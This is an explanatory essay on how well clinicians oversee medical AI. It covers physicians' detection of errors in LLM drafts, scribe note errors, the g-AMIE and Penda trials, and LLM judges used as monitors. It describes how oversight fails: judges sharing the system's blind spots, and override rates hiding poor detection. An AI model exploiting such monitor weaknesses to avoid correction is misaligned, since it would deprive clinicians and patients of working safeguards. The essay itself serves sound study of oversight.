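In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, and the average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four errors. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

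Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A record of edits is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer caught the important errors. For example, the nurse who edited a line in the reply about swollen ankles may have improved only the greeting.

It's unclear whether reviewers find it harder to spot missing information than wrong information. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, suggests they do, because they have to recognise what is absent. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Biro's experiment included only four faulty drafts, too few to settle the question.

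### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias was a known problem in aviation before anyone documented it in medicine. A doctor who reads an AI draft sees an answer before she has worked out her own, and looking for reasons to reject it takes extra effort.

Fluent text may make errors harder to catch, because an LLM's false sentences read much like its true ones. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide omissions (quoted in The Hospitalist). However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the effect of fluency a plausible concern that the studies it identified did not test directly.

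Older speech-recognition software isn't generative, so it offers an indirect comparison. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in the software's notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers had at least two advantages, since errors were common and a misheard word often produces nonsense. The result shows that people can review a machine's text well, but not which advantage mattered.

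When errors are rare, a reviewer has little reason to keep looking for them. Suppose a nurse reads 50 drafts a day, 1% of them have a serious error, and she catches a third of those. She will receive a draft with a serious error about every two working days and catch one about every six. The rest of the time, careful reading and quick approval appear to have the same result. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their experiment may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine, even though 22% were faulty. Vigilance could fall further in a clinic where serious errors are rarer.

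Careful review also uses up the time that the tools are supposed to save. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which would come to 90 minutes over 20 consultations. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians at a rural US health system. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may take longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves. A clinic that introduces drafts to save time therefore pressures its reviewers to check them less thoroughly.

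*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that reviewers defer to the AI more when its answer is hard to check. It also reports that the AI's explanations don't consistently help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

### Faulty advice about diagnoses

Training in how LLMs fail does not reliably protect doctors from automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers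 had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. They had more than 12 minutes per case, so a severe shortage of time probably doesn't explain the gap.

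The trial compares bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap could be the loss of useful help, and the physicians who got faulty advice may have done no worse than they would have alone. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice misleads people. *Cognitive reshaping* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without it, though that study may have used a non-generative tool.

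*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compared physicians' answers before and after they saw an LLM's output. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer could mean the physician correctly ignored the model.

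Automation bias can be reduced. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which cues about how far to trust each ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

### Errors in scribe notes

Notes written by ambient scribes contain many errors for reviewers to catch. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings, either of real clinicians with actors as patients or of US clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One AI model flagged possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a panel of models then tried to refute each flagged error.

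At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. One note recorded a definite aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. Some notes of telephone consultations described physical examinations that couldn't have happened. The scribes had no patient records, which some clinics would supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

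Between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes contained an error, depending on how strict the checker was. The researchers work for a firm that evaluates AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they published their findings and prompts for others to check.

They also asked two clinicians to check samples of the surviving errors. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The paper acknowledges that its design can't show whether the flags were accurate or the clinicians tended to accept whatever they were asked to check. Researchers who use people to validate an automated audit can therefore have the same problem as clinics that use people to check a scribe.

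*One note in three* measures errors in drafts, not how many of them a signing doctor would catch. In the 2024 pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 AI notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them, so doctors who look for omissions in their own notes do find some. That figure can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because it excludes the omissions the physicians missed.

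Notes written by people are also imperfect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some of these may be facts that a doctor reasonably left out. Still, a fair test of an AI scribe with human review would compare the resulting notes with those doctors write themselves, not with perfect ones.

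### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

Clinicians can also lower a system's accuracy by failing to use its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, half of whom could consult an LLM alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only their usual resources.

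That trial used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, and many physicians at the time had little experience with such tools. Later results for physicians working with AI are more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites signs of larger gains when doctors receive training or use the system in a collaborative workflow. Its own experiment used live simulated consultations instead of written cases, and still found signs of overreliance.

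These gains show that clinicians can do better with AI than without it, but not that clinicians with AI do better than AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, says that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks.

Review may still be useful despite these results. In most of the trials, physicians used the model to help them reach their own diagnosis, whereas a reviewer decides whether to stop a finished output. A doctor who would score below the model across a hundred cases might still stop the one reply that would have killed someone, and an average score gives little information about that ability.

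### When review leaves fewer errors

Review removes some errors and can introduce others. Three numbers determine whether it leaves fewer errors overall:

- *p* is the share of the system's outputs that contain an error.
- *d* is the detection rate, assuming that reviewers properly correct every error they notice.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, assuming that each wrong change causes an error.

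The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If a system drafts 1,000 replies with *p* = 5%, *d* = 30% and *f* = 2%, it gets 50 wrong. The reviewers correct 15 of these, leaving 35. They also introduce errors into 2% of the 950 correct replies, which adds 19. After review, 54 replies are wrong, or 5.4%, which is four more than without review. At two minutes a reply, the review would take the clinic 33 hours.

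Review reduces the number of errors only when *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. The table shows the detection rate reviewers must exceed.

| Outputs with an error (*p*) | If reviewers spoil 0.5% of correct outputs | If they spoil 1% | If they spoil 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 99% | Impossible |
| 5% | 9.5% | 19% | 38% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9% | 18% |
| 30% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |

Review is easiest to justify for error-prone systems. Suppose doctors catch a third of errors, as in Biro's experiment, and about 31% of scribe notes contain an error, as in *One note in three*. Review would then help unless doctors spoiled more than about 15% of the good notes, which seems unlikely. This calculation assumes one error per faulty note, but many had several, and a doctor would have to catch them all to correct the note. For a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the same doctors would do net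 harm if they spoiled more than about one correct output in 300.

The formula counts all errors equally, which communities may not want. In the example with 1,000 replies, reviewers remove 15 errors and add 19. If the 15 are missed emergencies and the 19 are clumsy or slightly wrong sentences, the review does much more good than harm. Review reduces total harm if the errors removed are, on average, more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the errors added. Clinics therefore need to know which errors their reviewers catch as well as how many.

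Experiments that only plant errors can estimate *d* but not *f*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that allows a rough estimate of both. It used simulated suggestions from a non-generative system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

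| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives *d*. The middle column implies that *f* was between 18% and 20%, because readers gave a wrong answer that often after a correct suggestion. In the set of 40, *p* was 30% because the researchers deliberately made that share of the suggestions wrong. With these values, the formula gives a final error rate of about 38% for the inexperienced readers, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Even with so many errors to correct, only the very experienced readers improved on the suggestions, and only slightly.

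These figures don't apply directly to drafted replies. A radiologist choosing a category makes a new judgment each time, but a nurse can leave an acceptable draft unchanged, so her *f* is probably much lower. A clinic could estimate its own *f* by having a second clinician compare a sample of drafts with the replies staff sent.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. An experienced doctor could lose a skill through lack of practice, and a new doctor might never acquire it. Experiments that last an afternoon can't detect either effect.

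In the mammography results, which come from a non-generative tool, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get the right answer when the tool's suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI. If experience of working unaided protects senior doctors, a generation that always starts from an AI draft may be less protected. But the senior radiologists may also differ in other ways, and these comparisons between people don't show that anyone's skill declined.

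Suppose a service has a system with a 5% error rate and reviewers who introduce errors into 1% of correct outputs. If the reviewers caught errors at the very experienced radiologists' rate of 45.5%, review would cut the error rate to 3.7%. At the inexperienced readers' rate of 19.8%, review would leave the error rate almost unchanged, at 5.0%. A decline in detection could be hard to see, because staff would still be approving outputs as before, only with fewer corrections. A manager might take the fall in corrections as a sign that the system had improved.

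Some losses of skill, such as typing notes quickly, may not matter if scribes work well. Oversight depends on the skills a reviewer needs to recognise a bad output, such as knowing what a child with ketoacidosis looks like. But a doctor may notice while writing a note that the history doesn't fit together, so delegating the writing could also weaken her reasoning.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

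Clinicians can fairly object that these experiments test them on strangers. The patients in Biro's study were invented, so the physicians had never treated them. A doctor who has treated a woman for ten years may know that her patient had a blood clot after her second pregnancy and understates her pain, and could therefore spot a dangerous reply that a stranger would approve. The doctor was also present at the consultation that her scribe recorded. Topaz points out that scribes can document only what somebody says aloud, so only the doctor can add a tremor that she noticed but didn't mention. *Why are humans still in the loop* similarly says that reasoning tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

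Records from real use suggest that clinicians don't accept every draft an AI system offers them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York City handled AI-drafted replies between October 2023 and August 2024. Overall, they used 19.4% of the drafts. However, clinicians can ignore a draft because it is unhelpful or because the message needs no answer, so this figure doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous error in a draft they liked.

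Knowing the patient also helps a doctor catch only some errors. It doesn't help them notice, for example, that the vaccination advice in a draft is out of date. In many clinics, a nurse or covering doctor who has never met the patient answers the messages. Laboratory conditions can also make errors easier to catch, since nobody interrupts the participants and they know that researchers are studying their work. Clinicians may therefore catch more errors than the experiments suggest when they know the patient and have time, and fewer when they don't.

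### Departures from values

All the detection results above concern factual or clinical mistakes. None of these experiments measured how often reviewers notice when a medically reasonable output goes against what the patient or the community wants.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing oversight of community values. They assessed bias as well as changes in physicians' decisions, and communities want equal treatment. But they tested whether AI assistance makes physicians' decisions more biased, which doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice an unfair recommendation.

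Reviewers may catch errors about values less reliably than errors of fact. A nurse can look up a dose, but she has nothing to check the draft against unless somebody has recorded that the patient would accept more pain to stay alert. If she shares the priorities reflected in the draft, it will also look right to her. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a viewpoint in The Lancet in which Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that oversight built around a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. They support this with social theory rather than a measured detection rate.

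Here too, reviewers can make wrong changes. Suppose a patient has said that she wants to avoid hospital if she safely can, and the LLM drafts a reply that respects this. A cautious doctor might change the reply to send her to hospital. A study that scored only clinical safety could count that as a good correction, even though the patient would consider it an error.

Researchers could measure this with a small change to Biro's design. They could put a clear preference in each invented patient's record, write some medically sound drafts that ignore it, and count how many the reviewers correct. They could also count how often reviewers override drafts that follow the preference. A separate test for community rules would show reviewers drafts that break a rule residents have agreed on, such as always offering the option of talking to a person. This test would still miss departures that appear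 only across many conversations, such as the Sichuan chatbot's shift from medicines to medical tests.

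## What makes oversight effective rather than nominal?

A nurse who misses most of the errors in AI-drafted replies may be careless, or her clinic may have given her a task that hardly anyone could do well. In a 2026 npj Digital Medicine commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for human judgement to protect patients. Reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. They want organisations to build in these conditions from the purchase of a tool until its withdrawal, so that safety doesn't depend on one person's vigilance.

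### What each condition requires

Reviewers need to know how their own system tends to fail, which a general course on AI may not teach. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Suppose a clinic's LLM drafts replies from a patient's last three messages and has no access to her blood results. A nurse who doesn't know this may approve a draft that says "your recent tests look fine". The clinic could keep a one-page list of the information the system lacks and the mistakes it has made, and go through it with staff each month. It could then give reviewers a short quiz on the list and count the correct answers.

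Lack of time is easier to detect. Most people need more than half a minute just to read a 150-word draft, without checking the patient's record, so an approval after eight seconds means nobody read it properly. The clinic could track the share of approvals made faster than reading speed, and add staff or send nurses fewer drafts when that share rises. Forcing the nurse to wait before approving would be a poor remedy, because she could leave the draft open while she does something else.

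A reviewer may have formal authority to override an AI tool but face extra work and legal risk when she uses it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Her hospital could promise in writing to support reasonable overrides and make rejecting an output as quick as accepting it. Two useful measures would be how many extra minutes a rejection takes and how often managers reverse a rejection.

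A person with the knowledge, time and authority to correct an error may still act too late. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda was developing AI Consult, an LLM tool that warns clinicians about possible errors during a visit. In early tests, the tool checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes typing in a section of the record. A clinic can monitor timeliness by recording the share of corrections that take effect before the patient acts on the original advice.

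A clinic could meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who miss errors, so it also needs evidence about results.

### A doctor between the AI and the patient

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text but is not allowed to tell them what is wrong or what to do. After the interview, it writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A doctor reads both alongside the full transcript and edits them, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do this whenever she is free, because the interview is already over.

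In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 invented cases with known answers. They went through each case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

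g-AMIE mostly kept to its rule. Raters found that it had given no individual advice in 90.0% of conversations, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the early-career physicians. An automated rating found its leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the same two groups. Reviewing one of its cases took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

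The doctors' review was less impressive. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, but the independent physicians judged that the doctors had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and worsened them in 21.7%. When the early-career physicians had written the draft, edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of cases.

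There are several reasons not to conclude that the doctors made things worse overall. A good draft has more room to get worse than to improve. The doctors also removed invented details and added advice about seeking more urgent care, changes that the rating scales measured poorly. They also had no training in this unfamiliar task.

The study also left out one of the four conditions on purpose. The doctors didn't know whether a person or an AI had done the interview, so they couldn't look for the mistakes that g-AMIE tends to make. Some said afterwards that they wanted more flexible ways to intervene, by escalating care and contacting the patient directly. Doctors who know the system and can call the patient might do better.

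A clinic that adopted this design would have to decide how to handle emergencies. Under the study's definition, telling a woman with a tight chest to call an ambulance would seem to count as individual advice, and she can't wait until a doctor is free to approve it.

### Alerts during the visit

AI Consult works the other way round, because the software checks the clinician. But the clinician also oversees the software, since she decides whether to act on each warning. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. When one of them finishes a section of the record, an LLM reviews it and shows one of three signals:

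- Green means no concerns.
- Yellow marks advice that she can open or ignore.
- Red marks a possible safety problem, in a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues.

In the 2025 study, which OpenAI funded and helped write, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The researchers analysed 39,849 visits, and physicians who didn't know about the tool rated a random sample of the records. In the main study period, history-taking errors were 32% less common among clinicians with AI Consult, diagnostic errors 16% and treatment errors 13%. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The raters saw only the records, so some of the improvement could reflect better note-writing rather than better care.

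#### The role of coaching

The tool had much less effect in its first month. Penda also ran it in the background for clinicians who didn't have access, which let managers compare the two groups. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts.

Penda then began coaching its staff. It appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to help colleagues, discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved red alerts compared with her colleagues'. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

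The improvement can't be credited to coaching alone, because during the first month Penda also cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't do. No group of clinicians used the improved tool without coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of these changes.

The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues see this as a sign that clinicians learned from the tool. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger an alert.

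#### What happened to patients

Fewer errors in the records haven't yet measurably improved patients' health. In follow-up calls for the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a subsequent randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the unadjusted rate was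 slightly higher with the tool.

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a small benefit, roughly 14 times as many as this one enrolled. Still, expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

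The trial also suggests how clinicians handle alerts when they have no added incentive to respond. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged only 28.4% of these decisions to be justified. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel considered safe, because there were only 82 other alerts. The most common mistake was therefore probably to ignore good advice or follow only part of it. A detection rate would not measure this, because it counts only the system's errors.

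### Using a model to choose what people check

A clinic whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations can't have a nurse read them all. It could use an LLM judge, a second model that scores or flags the chatbot's answers, and have the nurse read only the flagged ones. g-AMIE includes a judge that screens each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. The judge can try up to three times to rewrite a reply that contains such advice, but it doesn't send cases to a person. The medication-instruction pipeline that Jerry and colleagues built holds a suspect text until a person has reviewed it.

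A judge's decisions can only be as clear as the rule it applies. When three people labelled earlier AI conversations for individual medical advice, they agreed about 80% of the time, so a judge that matched one of them perfectly would still sometimes look wrong to the others.

A less visible problem is that the judge may miss the same errors the system makes. Two LLMs trained on much the same text may reproduce the same outdated vaccination advice, so one won't flag it when the other writes it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are dangerous, and a nurse catches three-quarters of the dangerous answers that the judge flags.

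| | Judge's misses unrelated to the chatbot's errors | Judge shares the chatbot's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers flagged (of 50) | 40 | 20 |
| Stopped by the nurse | 30 | 15 |
| Reaching patients | 20 | 35 |

The nurse sees fewer alarms in the second case, so a manager could think the chatbot had become safer. Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem. The judge might flag 80% of errors that people invented for the test and still miss most of the errors the chatbot actually makes.

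AI Consult gives some idea of how many errors can remain after an LLM monitor has checked the work, although it monitors people rather than AI. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits whose final signal for diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% of those whose final signal was green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1% and 33.6%. Red visits were therefore worth reviewing, but errors were too common in green visits to justify skipping them. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same in red visits (29.4%) as in green ones (30.7%). Some of these errors are debatable, since two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained one.

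Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% by GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% by o3's, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' ratings. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, so the two models may have favoured care that a related model had shaped. They may also have rated more consistently than the 108 physicians, and inconsistent ratings tend to hide real differences between groups. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but a developer that measures its product only with its own models cannot rule out bias towards related models.

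A clinic can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different developer, although models from different companies may still share training text. Simple rules can also catch some errors. For example, software can compare a drafted dose with the prescription without relying on an LLM. A clinic that uses both measures still needs people to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

### Why the override rate misleads

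The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure to collect about them because software can record it automatically. A rate near zero is a reasonable warning sign. But if two nurses each read 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error, they can have the same override rate even though one catches far more of those errors than the other.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
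|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts corrected (of 50) | 45 | 5 |
| Sound drafts changed (of 950) | 15 | 55 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |

Real clinics show a similar gap. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which Penda's clinicians had asked an earlier version of AI Consult for advice. The clinicians made no changes in response in 62% of visits. But reviewers judged 115 of the responses to contain harmful advice, and 67 of those (58%) were at least partly reflected in the final record.

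That 42% is one of the few estimates of a detection rate from live care, but it has a flaw. In nearly a third of the harmful responses, the tool had left out an important possible diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of it either, the reviewers may have counted the omission as adopted advice. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed as a result.

Penda's measure for coaching, the rate of red alerts a clinician leaves unresolved, has a related weakness because it rises even when she is right to reject an alert. In the later trial, the panel rated 4.2% of red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Ranking clinicians by their rate of unresolved alerts therefore puts slight pressure on them to accept bad advice, and this would matter more with a less accurate tool. Penda could have avoided the problem by excluding alerts that a second clinician judged to be wrong.

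### Planted test cases

A clinic can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting drafts with known errors among the real ones. This is much like Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted replies, but it tests reviewers during ordinary work, with the usual interruptions and workload. If a nurse approves a planted draft, the software blocks it and shows her what she missed. Planted drafts should concern invented patients, so that a software fault can't send one to a real person.

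Suppose a nurse reads 50 real drafts a day and the clinic adds one draft with a planted error. After 12 weeks she has seen 60 planted errors. If she caught 40, her measured detection rate is 67%, and the true rate probably lies between 54% and 77%. This is precise enough to tell a good arrangement from a bad one, but not to detect a drop of five percentage points. A clinic with several reviewers could pool their results to get a more precise estimate sooner.

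The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number, since obvious typos would make reviewers look more effective than they are. The clinic should include errors its own system has made, partly because an LLM judge is most likely to miss those, and should run the same cases through the judge. It should also include some sound but unusual drafts to see how often reviewers make them worse. Residents could write a few cases too, such as a polite and medically correct reply that ignores a patient's request to speak to a person. A nurse who catches every wrong dose but approves all of these replies is enforcing only part of what the residents asked for.

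Planting faulty drafts to test reviewers can change how carefully they review. If 1% of real drafts have a serious error, one planted draft a day raises the share of faulty drafts to about 3%, and a nurse who finds errors more often may look harder for them. That is a benefit, but the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues. Staff should know that the clinic plants drafts, and managers should use the results mainly to adjust workload and training, because a nurse who expects punishment for a miss may protect herself by changing nearly everything.

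### Who answers for a missed error?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, which allows companies to deploy their systems faster. The arrangement relies on doctors who are already short of time and attention to catch a complex system's errors reliably, and the evidence on detection rates gives good reason to doubt that they can.

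A doctor who catches a mistake corrects one note, while the developer may be able to correct its cause for every customer. If doctors bear the cost of the mistakes that get through, the developer has less reason to fix the cause. The thyroid case suggests that fear of liability could also produce the same behaviour as automation bias, because a doctor who expects blame for overriding the tool has a reason to defer to it.

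*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides the governance of medical AI into work that national bodies can do, work that each hospital must do, and a large share left to the individual clinician. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan urges policymakers to reduce the clinician's share. The Lancet viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh summarises is harsher, and describes human-in-the-loop oversight as serving "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection".

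Legal blame does not always fall on the doctor alone. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* explains that a physician might be responsible as the final decision-maker, but a health care organisation may share liability if it deploys an untested tool or fails to train its staff, and a developer may be liable for a flawed system. In practice, the doctor may still be the easiest to pursue because her name is on the note.

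The case for keeping professionals accountable is that patients need someone who can make a decision and explain it. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, states that "Accountability cannot be automated." In ai@cam's public dialogues, people consistently wanted health workers to stay in control of decisions. A doctor who isn't accountable for a decision also has less reason to read the AI's draft carefully. But ai@cam warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already settled in practice. It largely agrees with Toro-Tobon and colleagues about what goes wrong, and recommends protecting the points where people exercise judgement, including by limiting which actions AI can take.

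Moving all liability to developers would create its own problems. Chen and colleagues attributed the Sichuan chatbot's preference for tests over medicines to developers' fear of lawsuits. If developers had to pay for every error, their systems might recommend even more tests and hospital visits, which would inconvenience patients who never agreed to that trade-off. It seems fairer and more useful to hold each party responsible for what it can control. For example, a nurse who has time to read a draft can control whether she reads it, but not how many drafts arrive or what the last update changed.

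### Duties written into contracts

The UK Commission recommends something close to this. Under the "shared-responsibility model" that HTN describes, manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators would each have their own responsibilities, and contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out theirs. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have a clear process for reporting when a product's performance worsens, and to face financial penalties if they break the law.

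The Commission's recommendations don't prescribe particular terms for the four conditions, but the invented clinic could build its contract and staff policies around them.

| Condition | Developer's duty | Clinic's duty | Nurse's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Disclose known errors and announce every update | Brief staff before an update reaches patients | Report new kinds of error |
| Time | State how long a proper review took in tests | Provide enough staff for that | Say when the workload makes review impossible |
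| Authority | Make rejecting a draft as quick as approving it | Support reasonable overrides | Reject drafts she can't stand behind |
| Ability to intervene | Provide a way to hold messages and stop the system | Keep someone on duty who can reach patients | Act on urgent cases within an agreed time |

Suppose an AI drafts a reply telling a patient to ignore a swollen calf, a nurse approves it, and the patient turns out to have a blood clot. If an unannounced update caused the mistake, the developer breached its duty. If the clinic gave the nurse 300 drafts to review in two hours, or 24 seconds each, the clinic breached its duty. If she had plenty of time but approved the draft without reading it, she is responsible. Records of updates, workloads and review times would let an investigator determine whether one or more of these failures occurred.

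Contracts between developers and clinics leave gaps. The patient isn't a party to them, so clear terms don't by themselves get her an apology or compensation. The Commission separately recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring health organisations together to make sure patients have access to redress. A large developer could also push the risk back onto a small clinic, and these contracts don't cover a doctor who asks a consumer chatbot a question on a personal phone.

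Sharing responsibility could also let each party blame the others. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) supports the shared model but ties it to clear lines of accountability. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, also welcomes the Commission's proposal that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people's abilities, limits and working conditions affect the way they use a device. Manufacturers who followed such advice would have to consider a nurse with 24 seconds per draft when designing the product. HSSIB has begun investigating ambient scribes in hospitals, where the doctor who signs the note is often the last person who could catch a mistake.

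## Can human review be reduced as a system proves itself?

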